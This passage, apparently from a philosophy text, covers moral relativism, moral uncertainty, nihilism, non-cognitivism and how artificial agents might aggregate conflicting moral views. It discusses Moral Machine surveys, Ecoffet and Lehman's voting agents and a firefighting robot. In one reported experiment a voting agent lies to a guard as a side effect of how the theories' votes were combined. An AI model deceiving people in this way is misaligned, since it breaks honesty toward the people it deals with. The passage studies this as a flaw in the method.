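A pluralist can believe that one morality is true for everyone, even if it leaves some choices open, but a relativist can't. If moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, the agent on the footbridge can't ask which theory is true without also asking whose standard applies.

Suppose she is the safety officer for two villages, Northfield and Southfield, which share a railway. Northfield's standard permits her to push the man or take his pack, but forbids her to wait while five people die. Southfield's permits her to take the pack or wait, but forbids her to push him. If relativism is true, she can know what each standard permits and forbids and still not know what to do, like the traveller caught between her own society's standard and the local one.

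Averaging won't help the safety officer in the usual way. Someone torn between utilitarianism and deontology thinks at least one of them is mistaken, and their credences measure how likely each is to be right. The safety officer thinks neither village is mistaken, so her credences could only measure how likely each standard is to be the one that applies to her, and there may be no fact about that.

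Good will doesn't help either. People in both villages may wish all six men well, but by Northfield's standard a caring person would not let the five die, while by Southfield's she would never kill the sixth to save them. A benevolent person will follow the right standard once she knows which it is, but she can't find out by becoming more benevolent.

### Disagreement and relative truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates two claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements are much more significant than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group.

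Anthropologists can test whether cultures disagree about morality, but disagreement wouldn't show that moral truth is relative. If two villages disagree about when their railway opened, at least one of them is wrong. Among the ancient Greek philosophers who noticed moral diversity, scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge, was more common than relativism. Relativism became prominent only in the twentieth century, largely through anthropology. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

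Relativists also differ over whose standard counts. Agent relativists use the standard of the person who acts, while appraiser relativists, who are more common, use the standard of the person making the judgement. Suppose a Southfield man pushes someone off a bridge to save five people, and a Northfield woman says he did nothing wrong. According to agent relativism, she is mistaken, because his village's standard forbids what he did. According to appraiser relativism, her judgement is true, and so is his neighbours' judgement that he did wrong.

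When a person is deciding what to do, she is both the agent and the judge, so on either view she should use her own standard. But this doesn't help someone who belongs to both villages. If she is an appraiser relativist, she also has to accept that some of the people she works for will correctly say she acted wrongly, whichever village's standard she follows.

Relativists have some trouble explaining what the villagers disagree about. If each villager means only that his own village's standard permits or forbids the push, they are all correct and nobody contradicts anyone. Tersman describes two replies. The first is that the villagers' attitudes conflict, since they want the safety officer to do different things. The second is that they are discussing a single claim whose truth varies with the standard of whoever assesses it. On this second view, nobody can truly say both villages are right,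 because no single standard makes both answers true.

### Gilbert Harman and David Wong

Gilbert Harman (not the Harman who thinks moral doubt is irrelevant to choice) bases his relativism on the connection between morality and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he is concerned with "inner judgments", judgements that a particular person ought to do something. He argues that such a judgement implies that the person has reasons that would motivate her. These reasons depend on what she wants or intends, so being rational isn't enough to give her them. She is likely to have them only if she has implicitly agreed with other people about how to act. So inner judgements are valid only among people who share an agreement, and an act can be right relative to one agreement and wrong relative to another.

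Harman's view seems to imply that if a contented killer has no part in any agreement against killing, nobody can validly judge that he ought to stop. Many philosophers therefore reject Harman's first step and hold that a person can have a duty whether or not it motivates her. His view also gives the safety officer two conflicting answers if she has implicitly made an agreement with each village, because she has no third agreement about which takes priority.

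Wong's relativism is more restrictive. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that part of the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements is that there is no single true morality. He compares traditions that highly value relationships and community with those that highly value personal autonomy and rights. He thinks human cultures developed moralities to promote and regulate cooperation and to make each person's motives coherent. Several moralities can do this, but not all can, so he concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified ones.

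Wong can therefore criticise a whole society using a test its members didn't choose. A standard that let the strong rob the weak whenever they liked would probably fail to support cooperation, however firmly people believed in it.

His test may not reduce the safety officer's two standards to one. Perhaps people can't cooperate if anyone who leans on a railing may be sacrificed, which would count against Northfield's standard. But runaway trolleys are rare, so Northfield's residents might still trust one another. If both standards pass, she still has to choose between them.

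### Which standard applies on the bridge

Suppose the safety officer grew up in Southfield, where the five workmen live. The large man lives in Northfield, and the bridge is on Northfield's land. The table shows what she may do under five possible rules, first with the pack available and then without it.

| Whose standard applies | With the pack | Without the pack |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | Slow or Wait | Wait |
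| The large man's | Slow or Push | Push |
| The workmen's | Slow or Wait | Wait |
| That of the place | Slow or Push | Push |
| Both villages' at once | Slow | Nothing |

The argument for using her own standard is that she can act on it with conviction. The rule assumes that she has just one standard and keeps it wherever she goes. If she moved to Northfield twenty years ago and has come to share its outlook, it is unclear which standard is hers. The rule also implies that, without the pack, a colleague from Northfield should do the opposite in the same emergency.

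The people affected have different standards, so the safety officer cannot settle the choice by following theirs, although doing so sounds more respectful. The man's village approves of pushing him, which is the only way to save all five workmen, but the workmen's village forbids it. She might defer to the man's village because he is the one she would be using, but she would then be assuming that his neighbours' standard can license his death, even if he has never agreed with them.

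Under the rule of place, people can know what to expect, as they do with traffic laws. But it is strange for moral permission to depend on territory. If the boundary ran across the middle of the bridge, she could make it permissible to kill the man by first leading him a few steps north.

If she does only what both standards accept, she takes the pack. This rule assumes that neither village should prevail over the other, and it gives no answer when no option meets both standards. Without the pack, for example, Northfield's standard forbids waiting and Southfield's forbids pushing. If she then waited by default, she would in effect be following Southfield's standard.

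All five rules permit her to take the pack, but only because both villages accept it. If Southfield were as strict about robbery as the deontological theory in the original footbridge table, even taking the pack would be unacceptable there, and she would have to choose between the rules.

Relativism doesn't settle which rule she should use, because each rule is itself a moral claim. If the rules are also relative, Northfield might accept the rule of place and Southfield the rule that people keep their own standard, and she still wouldn't know which to use. If one of the rules holds for everyone, at least one moral truth isn't relative.

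### Why relativists need not be tolerant

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that relativism about moral truth does not imply tolerance. People often suppose, however, that relativists should leave other societies alone. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes metaethical relativism from "normative relativism", the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality.

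We can see why by adding a third village, whose standard requires its members to punish their neighbours' sins. If moral truth is relative, it is true by their standard that they ought to interfere. A relativist who objects that everyone ought to be tolerant, whatever their standard, is claiming a moral truth that holds for everyone, which is what she denies. If she means only that her own society's standard requires tolerance, she may be right, but the third village can accept this and keep interfering.

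Relativism undermines the argument that a society should interfere with another because the other has made an objective moral mistake. But a society can have other reasons to interfere, such as the wish to protect someone. To conclude that societies should tolerate each other, the relativist needs a further moral premise, for example that we may interfere with people only if we could justify doing so to them.

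Wong's account of what morality is for offers another premise, that a morality has to help people cooperate. People who need one another's cooperation regularly disagree about morality, even within one village. A morality that left them no way to live peacefully with those who disagreed would be bad at helping them cooperate. So some willingness to accommodate other views arguably belongs in every adequate morality, including the third village's. The last chapter of *Natural Moralities*, Wong's earlier book, is about coping with moral difference. Wong also makes an ethical argument for extended inquiry into views that rival one's own.

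This is a better argument for tolerance than relativism alone provides, but it doesn't depend on relativism, because someone who believed in a single true morality could also accept that people must cooperate despite disagreeing. It also doesn't show how far accommodation should go. Wong considers female genital cutting and abortion. People who accommodate a practice may fail those it harms, especially in the case of genital cutting.

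### Whether disagreement is error

Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes, can accept that societies disagree and say that some are mistaken. Relativists have to show that error is not the best explanation. J. L. Mackie thought it wasn't, although he concluded that there are no moral facts. In his view, moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. He found this more plausible than the idea that people everywhere perceive objective values, most of them badly.

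Tersman points out that Mackie's explanation of moral variation leaves open whether moral facts exist. People could approve of monogamy because they practise it, and monogamy could also be objectively good. At most, the explanation shows that moral variation doesn't support realism. For variation to count directly against realism, an opponent needs another premise, such as David Wiggins's idea that people would agree on a moral truth in favourable circumstances. The case against realism then depends on whether the disagreements would survive if everyone were informed, impartial and careful.

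One piece of evidence that some moral disagreements would survive in ideal conditions comes from the United States. In 1996 the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett argued that some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the South than in the North because of a Southern "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a man with a violent reputation was less likely to have his cattle stolen. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this disagreement about violence might persist in ideal conditions, because it doesn't seem to come from ignorance of non-moral facts. But they admit that their conclusion is tentative. Northerners and Southerners might agree if they reflected on their views more systematically.

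Realists also argue that some disagreements are only apparent. Polygamy might be acceptable in one society's conditions but not in another's, even though both accept the same basic principles. Realists add that people now agree about some questions that once divided them, such as slavery, and that almost everyone thinks pain is bad and parents should look after their children. Mackie could reply that people agree about slavery because the way of life that supported it has largely gone. The nearly universal agreements are a more serious problem for relativists, although Wong can explain them too, since a society that neglected its children could hardly function.

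Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The footbridge case is still a problem for realists because philosophers disagree about it even when they know the facts and the arguments. But a disagreement that nobody can resolve doesn't favour relativism over scepticism, because one of the villages may be right even if its people can't prove it.

### When all the moral evidence fits rival theories

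Another recent argument supports scepticism. A deontologist may think that the agent must not push the man because he has a right not to be killed. A consequentialist can reach the same verdict by ranking outcomes so that, from the agent's position, her killing somebody is worse than five people dying. Philosophers call this "consequentializing". With enough changes to the ranking, the two theories could agree about which acts are right in every case and still disagree about why.

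Baumann, in *Skeptical Repercussions*, adapts an argument from the philosophy of science to such theories:

1. Even the best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdict about every act.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should not believe either.
4. So we should not believe even our best moral theories.

Critics have long suspected that the first step relies on a trick. Robert Nozick dismissed a similar strategy in 1974 as "gimmicky", because one can copy any theory's verdicts and attach a new explanation. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann considers Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* a better example. Parfit argues at length that the best Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories converge, without relying on a method that would work for any theory. But this supports the argument only if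 Parfit has found the best theories, which Baumann does not claim.

The second step is also open to doubt. Two theories may fit the same verdicts while one is simpler or explains them better. In astronomy, Kepler's ellipses described planetary motion more simply than the older system of circles upon circles, and later evidence supported him. Baumann replies that nothing similar has happened in ethics. Consequentialists have often claimed that their theory is simpler, but deontologists haven't given up theirs, and some doubt that simplicity is a virtue in a moral theory. This disagreement shows that appeals to simplicity have not persuaded philosophers, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity has no connection with truth.

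Someone might object to the third step by saying that she can keep her own explanation because she can see it is true. Baumann draws on Crispin Wright's reply that such confidence makes more sense in science, where one investigator may have had an instrument or a vantage point that others lacked. A philosopher explaining why killing is wrong has no comparable advantage.

Here, "underdetermined" describes the theory, because the evidence doesn't settle which theory is true. The choice of what to do may still be settled, since the rival theories agree about every act. In the case of the two villages, the standards conflict about the act, and the relativist says that each village's verdict is true by its own standard. Baumann's sceptic instead thinks that at most one of the rival explanations is true and that perhaps nobody can find out which.

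W. V. Quine worried that this kind of argument would lead to relativism in science, because two equally supported theories would each be true only relative to itself. He thought that theories with identical predictions must be the same theory in different words, as if someone had swapped "electron" and "molecule" throughout a textbook. Jamie Dreier makes a similar suggestion about moral theories. Baumann rejects it because people have some idea of what a good outcome is before they adopt any theory. The deontologist and the consequentialist can therefore disagree about what makes an outcome good and about whether outcomes are all that matters.

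Two deontological theories can agree about every act and gamble but differ in their exchange rate with utilitarianism. If the agent took only these two theories seriously, she could act without knowing which was true. But if she also has some credence in utilitarianism, the exchange rate can decide whether she should push the man or wait. She couldn't use verdicts about cases to determine which of the two theories to believe.

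Baumann thinks it quite obvious that the agent should not become, say, 30% Kantian and 25% consequentialist. That is reasonable if the theories agree about what to do, because she can withhold belief and lose nothing. But if they disagree, she still has to act, and she needs some way of taking both seriously.

### Giving some credence to nihilism

An agent may also doubt whether morality is the kind of thing she has assumed it to be. Suppose she has 0.1 credence in nihilism, the view that no option is better or worse than any other. A nihilist thinks the options have no value at all, rather than equal value, so her weighted averages are missing a number and her expected values are undefined. If nihilism instead meant that every option was worth 0, her expected values would all shrink by a tenth and their order would stay the same.

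Jacob Ross (2006), in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, argued that a rational agent may assume, for practical purposes, that nihilism is false. This is attractive because if nothing matters, she loses nothing by acting as if something did. But MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, objected that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences.

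A principle of this sort can lead to cyclic preferences, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent ignores any theory that doesn't rank the two options she is comparing. She has credence in three theories. The first ranks A above B but doesn't rank C against either. The second ranks B above C but doesn't rank A against either, and the third ranks C above A but doesn't rank B against either. Each pair is ranked by only one theory, so under this principle she should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

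MacAskill also thought that the problem extends beyond nihilism to any theory with enough incomparable options. In a later example, MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who can either save a hundred lives or prevent one other person's headache. She is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, but has 0.01% credence in a view on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. They first consider filling in that view's missing rankings in every possible way and requiring the same answer each time. One way assigns a value of a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. Even at 0.01% credence, this is enough to stop her from concluding that saving the lives is better.

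Their remedy is to rescale each completed version of the view to the same variance as utilitarianism, as they do for other theories that can't be compared. She should then save the hundred lives, however she fills in the rankings. If we apply the method to nihilism on the footbridge and also rescale the other two theories, taking the pack is best on every completion as long as her credence in nihilism is below about 15%. Above that, the pack and the push have no definite ranking.

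It is odd that a view on which nothing matters could have this effect. The method treats nihilism as if it ranked the options in a way nobody has discovered. It seems better to set nihilism aside and divide its credence proportionally among the other theories. The circle in the invented example is no objection, because it requires theories that rank some pairs of options but not others, and nihilism ranks none. The agent would still need MacAskill and colleagues' remedy, or something like it, for views that rank only a few pairs.

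Relativism is easier to include than nihilism. An agent who thinks Southfield's standard would apply to her if relativism were true can add that standard to her table as another column. It is harder to decide how large the numbers in that column should be. Ross classes relativism with nihilism as a "deflationary" view, one that seems to make ethical questions less important. But an act that is wrong only by Southfield's standard need not matter less to someone who fully accepts that standard. The agent has to compare the importance of a relative wrong with that of an absolute one, and relativism and absolutism may have too little in common for her to do so.

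### Certainty and importance

All these calculations assume that moral judgements are beliefs, which people can hold with more or less confidence. Non-cognitivists think moral judgements are desires or something similar. MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on papers by Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, argue that this view makes moral uncertainty surprisingly hard to explain.

A moral judgement can vary in both certainty and importance. The agent might be almost certain that taking the pack is a minor wrong and only suspect that pushing the man is a terrible one. A simple desire, however, has only one strength, which can represent how certain she is or how important the wrong is, but not both.

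One solution is to let the strength of her desire to leave the man alone represent importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire represent certainty. But if a demon threatened to harm her family unless she *wanted* to keep all her promises, she would strongly desire to have this desire without becoming any more certain that she ought to keep them.

Other non-cognitivists combine desires with beliefs. According to James Lenman, someone who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. Her certainty that the act is wrong is then an ordinary degree of belief that this improved self would disapprove. But Lenman has to describe the improved self in non-moral terms, for instance as clever and fully informed. The agent could be sure that a clever and fully informed version of herself would push the man and still doubt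 that pushing him is right.

Michael Ridge tries to capture this remaining doubt by adding the strength of her desire to do what the adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. This has the strange consequence that falling in love makes her less certain of her moral views, because it strengthens her other desires. Ridge could use the absolute strength of the desire instead, but then she would lose her moral certainty whenever depression weakened her desires.

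Sepielli's more structured version uses an attitude called "being for", which can be weak or strong, and applies it to blaming, which can be mild or severe. Someone who is weakly for severe blame thinks that an act may be a grave wrong, while someone who is strongly for mild blame is confident that it is a minor one. This separates certainty from importance, but MacAskill and colleagues think it still has several of the old problems. Depression could weaken the attitude without changing what the person thinks is right. A utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong and yet oppose blaming murderers because they think blame does more harm than good. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of being for something with the strength of a belief that 2 + 2 = 4, although people are plainly more certain of arithmetic than of utilitarianism.

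A non-cognitivist could say that moral uncertainty doesn't exist. MacAskill and colleagues don't find this credible, and they report that leading non-cognitivists also want to explain moral uncertainty rather than deny it. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that it is difficult to explain, and perhaps not impossible. Until someone explains it, a non-cognitivist can't easily use the rules for choosing under moral uncertainty. Even Makins's rule, which takes its values from the agent's own desires, requires her to multiply them by her credence in each theory.

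## Choosing on behalf of people who disagree

Suppose the agent on the footbridge is a safety officer acting for a whole town, so her own moral views are no longer the only ones that count. A survey shows that 60% of the residents are utilitarians and 40% accept the strict deontological theory. These percentages match the credences in her original table, so she could use them in place of those credences, average as before and take the pack. But the percentages measure how many people hold each view rather than how likely each view is to be true.

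### Shares of a population and credences

Suppose 60% of one town's residents are certain that utilitarianism is true, and the rest are certain that deontology is. In another town, every resident has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism. The average credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 in both towns, but only the second town's residents are uncertain. An agent who knew all this about either town could still be sure that utilitarianism is false.

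Researchers who apply theories of moral uncertainty to artificial agents often substitute an agent's credence in a moral theory for the share of people who support it, or the reverse. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, say that an agent's credences could come from its designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, explicitly use credences to represent the share of a group that supports each theory.

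To use the survey as evidence, the safety officer has to assume something about how reliable the residents are and whether they formed their views independently. Suppose that one of the two theories is true and that each of the 1,000 residents independently had a 51% chance of finding it. If she starts at even odds, each utilitarian multiplies the odds in favour of utilitarianism by 0.51/0.49, and each deontologist divides them by the same amount. The utilitarians outnumber the deontologists by 200, so the final odds are about 3,000 to 1. Her credence in utilitarianism should then be above 0.999, and on the original table she should push the man.

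If the residents had all copied their opinions from two equally reliable preachers, one on each side, she would learn nothing from the survey and her credence should stay at 0.5. If each resident had only a 49% chance of being right, the majority's support would be evidence against utilitarianism. So a 60–40 split can justify almost any credence, and it justifies 0.6 only by coincidence.

Real opinions are rarely independent. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge disputes from an online forum, then showed some of them what share of the forum's users disagreed with them, without giving any arguments. Among people who saw this share, 15.9% of judgements weakened, meaning that the person changed her verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Others who saw it became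 more confident. If the town has already seen one poll, a second poll will partly measure the effect of the first.

The safety officer could instead treat the 60% as a measure of how much say the utilitarians are entitled to, without assuming anything about whether they are right. She does have to believe that every resident has an equal claim to influence what happens on the bridge, which is itself a moral view. If she believes this, compromise is easier to defend than it was for a single doubter, because she would be ignoring people rather than theories, and people can complain about being ignored even when they are mistaken.

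### Theory, compromise or evidence

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an artificial system that makes decisions for many people should handle their moral disagreements. She thinks other disagreements are easier to classify. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the system should treat their opinions as evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, their preferences conflict, and the system should look for a plan they can both accept. Emma and Fred both want to go on holiday, but only if it is permissible, and they disagree about whether they have to give the money to charity instead. It isn't obvious whether the system should treat them like Alice and Bob, treat them like Carla and Dan, or apply a moral theory and ignore what they think.

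Robinson calls these responses epistemic, compromise and moral solutions. On the footbridge, they can lead to different choices.

With a moral solution, the safety officer applies a theory whatever the residents believe. She pushes the man if she chooses utilitarianism and waits if she chooses the deontological theory. The true theory would be the best choice, but she can only choose the one she thinks is true. She could look for principles that everyone accepts, but utilitarians and strict deontologists are unlikely to share one that settles this case. Or she could ask what people would agree to behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would have a 5/6 chance of dying if the officer waited, 1/3 if she took the pack and 1/6 if she pushed, so a self-interested person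 would want her to push. A deontologist can reply that the man still has a right to his life. Robinson argues that people can disagree about an imagined agreement as much as about any other moral theory.

With a compromise solution, the officer uses the residents' views to reach a fair or acceptable decision, but she has to choose a procedure. If each resident votes for one option, pushing the man wins by 60% to 40%. If the two groups bargain, with a lottery between their favourite options if they can't agree, they settle on the pack.

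Under an epistemic solution, the officer uses the disagreement to adjust her credences, then applies a rule such as maximising expected choiceworthiness. She takes the pack if her credence in utilitarianism is 0.5 or 0.6 after the survey, and pushes the man if it has risen to 0.999.

Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest, because they are implausible if they don't rely on agreement and incomplete if they do. She finds it harder to choose between compromise and epistemic solutions. Compromise has no clear advantage in winning people's acceptance, because an epistemic solution can also give everyone's opinion equal weight, and neither can guarantee that everyone will accept the result. Compromise also may not benefit from the wisdom of crowds. If discovering moral truth is like discovering the laws of physics, a vote would produce "folk morality", much as a vote on physics would produce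 folk physics. An epistemic solution at least allows the officer to give some opinions more weight than others.

### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson argues that the choice between compromise and evidence should depend on moral risk, which is the chance of making a moral mistake and what one would lose by making it. She starts from the fact that people can also disagree about how to handle disagreement. Suppose residents dispute whether the law should require seatbelts. The decision-maker might be unsure about seatbelts but certain that a vote is the right way to decide. If residents also dispute whether to vote, the decision-maker faces the same kind of regress as an agent who doubts her rule for moral uncertainty. The decision-maker has to start with a procedure that not everyone accepts and that might be wrong. Robinson calls such starting points "morally risky design choices".

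Nobody can avoid these choices, so Robinson proposes making the ones that carry the least moral risk. Which choices those are depends on the quality of the information. For example, a system that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then sought a compromise might be riskier than one that used moral philosophers' views as evidence about whether people have a right to healthcare. Better data about people's views and weaker philosophical evidence could reverse that. Epistemic solutions seem designed to limit moral risk, but they depend on knowing what counts as good moral evidence, and people may be less sure about that than about the original question.

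The proposal helps the safety officer somewhat. If a small error in her assumptions about the residents' reliability would lead her to kill a man, she has a reason not to rely on those assumptions. But to judge which procedure risks the larger moral loss, she must compare a wrongful killing with several avoidable deaths, so she again needs a way to compare stakes between theories. The residents will also disagree about whether overruling them is a serious wrong in itself or hardly matters as long as she saves the most lives, and a measure of moral risk has to take a position on that.

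### What large surveys found

Edmond Awad and colleagues collected the largest set of opinions on such cases, about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, in the Moral Machine experiment, which they published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes that would each kill someone. The researchers varied how many characters were at risk, whether they were humans or pets, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether it endangered passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

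The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their answers into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included many Latin American countries. Visitors chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country.

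In 2020 Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries had judged three versions of the trolley problem. On average across countries, 81% endorsed sacrificing one person in the switch case, 72% in the case where the side track loops back, and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, which the researchers took as a sign that it comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. The percentages varied a good deal between countries, and people were less willing to endorse a sacrifice where it is hard to leave relationships and form new ones. This may be because people who refuse to sacrifice others seem more trustworthy, which matters more when friends are hard to replace.

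Public support for pushing the man was much higher than support among professional philosophers. 22% of the philosophers favoured pushing, though they could also decline to take a side. Average public support was so close to one half that an officer who followed the local majority would push him in some countries and not in others. If people give their answers partly because those answers make them look like good friends, the differences between countries are poor evidence about whether pushing is right.

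### Whether popular preferences are a guide to what is right

The Moral Machine's visitors also tended to save people of high social status over people of low status. Few would conclude from this that a homeless person's life matters less than an executive's. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that a self-driving car's values need broad acceptance from society but denies that acceptance is enough. If people collectively favour immoral principles, he argues, that is a moral reason to reject their answer. And if killing is worse than letting die, designers have some reason to build that distinction into cars, whether or not the public's values reflect it.

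Keeling was answering Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks that trolley cases are about what one person should choose, whereas society has to choose together. Robinson quotes a practical argument from Awad and colleagues for consulting the public. If ethicists agreed on how cars should behave and citizens rejected their answer, people might refuse to use the cars and lose the benefits. This is a good reason to find out what the public will accept, but it doesn't make the public's preferences right.

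A defender of the surveys could go further and treat the answers as moral evidence. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) distinguishes describing people's reactions to trolley cases from working out what is right. He allows that the reactions are some evidence of what is right, since otherwise philosophers would have no reason to study them. But people react differently to the switch and footbridge cases, even though they also judge, more generally, that the two don't differ in any morally important way. Königs thinks nobody has found a convincing principle that resolves this conflict, and he advises people who work on the ethics of self-driving cars to rely on general judgements rather than reactions to cases.

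If he is right, large trolley surveys use the wrong questions, however many people answer them. The three cases came out in the same order in all 42 countries, which is slight evidence against him because no single culture's prejudices can explain it. But people everywhere experience the same optical illusions, so a reaction can be universal and still mislead.

### Drawing a theory at random

The safety officer could actually hold the lottery that the delegates in a moral parliament only imagine. She would draw a theory at random, giving each group's theory a chance proportional to the group's size, and do what the chosen theory recommends.

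Ecoffet and Lehman's first objection is that a random draw never produces a compromise. Suppose one option is worth 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 100, and a third is worth 99 on both. The draw can never select the third option because it isn't the favourite on either theory, and for the same reason it can never select the pack in the footbridge case.

Their second objection is the "doomsday button", option D in this table.

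| Theory | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39.9% | 0 | 50 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Second | 60% | 100 | 50 | 25 | −10,000 |
| Third | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Option D might, for example, shut down the internet for ever, which only a theory hostile to all technology would favour. A single draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selecting it. But if the agent draws afresh for each decision, it has about a 63% chance of choosing D at least once in 1,000 decisions. Drawing once and keeping to the result would limit the danger from one agent. However, many teams might build such agents, and each agent would have to draw again whenever it revised the weights.

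A town could exclude from the draw any option that nearly everyone considers terrible. This would stop the internet's opponents, but someone would have to decide how terrible an option must be and how many people must think so.

### Agents that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman made an early attempt to build agents that act on several moral theories at once. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent moved around a small grid containing a trolley and the people in its path. Each theory had its own rewards, which Ecoffet and Lehman set themselves. In one version, the agent had three options, and the number of people on the main track varied.

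| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Turn the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

They tried two main ways of voting. In Nash voting, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a series of steps, and the agent multiplies the votes by its credence in each theory. The programs learn to vote in whatever way best serves their theory against the others.

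In variance voting, the programs can't vote tactically. Ecoffet and Lehman rescale each theory's values by their variance, as MacAskill and colleagues do for single choices. But Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it.

Under Nash voting, the agent pushed the man when it had more credence in utilitarianism and did nothing when it had more in deontology. It almost never chose the reasonable compromise of turning the trolley towards the two people. Under variance voting, it chose that compromise when its credences were fairly close, and more readily as X grew.

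To see why, suppose X is 5 and this is the only choice the agent will ever face. The two columns then have the same spread, so variance voting reduces to a plain weighted average. The agent should do nothing if its credence in utilitarianism is below 0.25, turn the trolley if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and push the man if it is above 0.75.

Nash voting was also insensitive to stakes when the agent had a single choice between killing one person and letting X people die. Neither program could gain by saving votes, so the theory with more credence won, however large X was. When the agent faced two such choices in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

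Variance voting had a different fault, which Nash voting avoided. When Ecoffet and Lehman added an option that was far worse than the others under both theories, the agent often switched from saving the larger group to doing nothing. The new option increased the spread of the utilitarian values more than that of the deontological ones, which weakened the utilitarian vote on the other options.

Another experiment shows a danger for any group that decides in stages. The agent could push the large man only after lying to a guard. Lying was neutral on the utilitarian theory and slightly wrong on the deontological one. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian program voted for the lie because its estimates were calculated as if it would also control the next step. It then lost the vote on pushing, so the agent lied and saved nobody. This was worse than doing nothing on the deontological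 theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed the problem by basing each program's estimates on a prediction of what the agent would actually do next, given the other theory's votes.

Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments show that a way of voting that seems fair for one choice may work badly over several. The experiments can't show which option is right, because the moral values were inputs, and Ecoffet and Lehman don't claim that any of their methods is best.

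### An option that loses on every theory and still wins

Ecoffet and Lehman kept each theory's weight the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil think this is a mistake, because people usually state their moral preferences about simplified cases, while agents act in particular circumstances. For example, a robot with little computing power may be bad at predicting consequences, so it should perhaps give less weight to theories that depend on such predictions. A simple rule can also fail in unexpected situations, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles.

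They illustrate this with another firefighting robot, in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because the country is under blockade. The right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only the insulin or the patient. It predicts that the blockade will continue and that the insulin will save more lives, but it has too little time and computing power to be sure.

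Suppose 60% of people support act utilitarianism and judge each act by its results. The other 40% support a two-level theory, so they follow moral rules where those apply and calculate results where they don't. The two-level theory has a rule that favours saving the patient but none about insulin. The left room scores one point higher than the right under both theories.

Szabo and Modgil adjust the weights by multiplying each theory's share by the reliability of its judgement of that option, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The reliability is 0.1 where the robot has to calculate consequences and 1 where it can follow a rule.

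- **Left room:** both theories rely on calculation. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which rescale to the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
- **Right room:** only act utilitarianism relies on calculation. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

The robot then averages the values of each room, using that room's own weights.

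| Option | Act utilitarianism | Two-level theory | Adjusted weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 0.13, 0.87 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although going left is better according to both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option over its rival if it is better on every theory. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can violate the principle once context affects the weights.

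Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of women than men in each department but a lower proportion overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the right room wins because its average depends mostly on the theory that gives both rooms high scores. They conclude that the violation is not a fault in their method.

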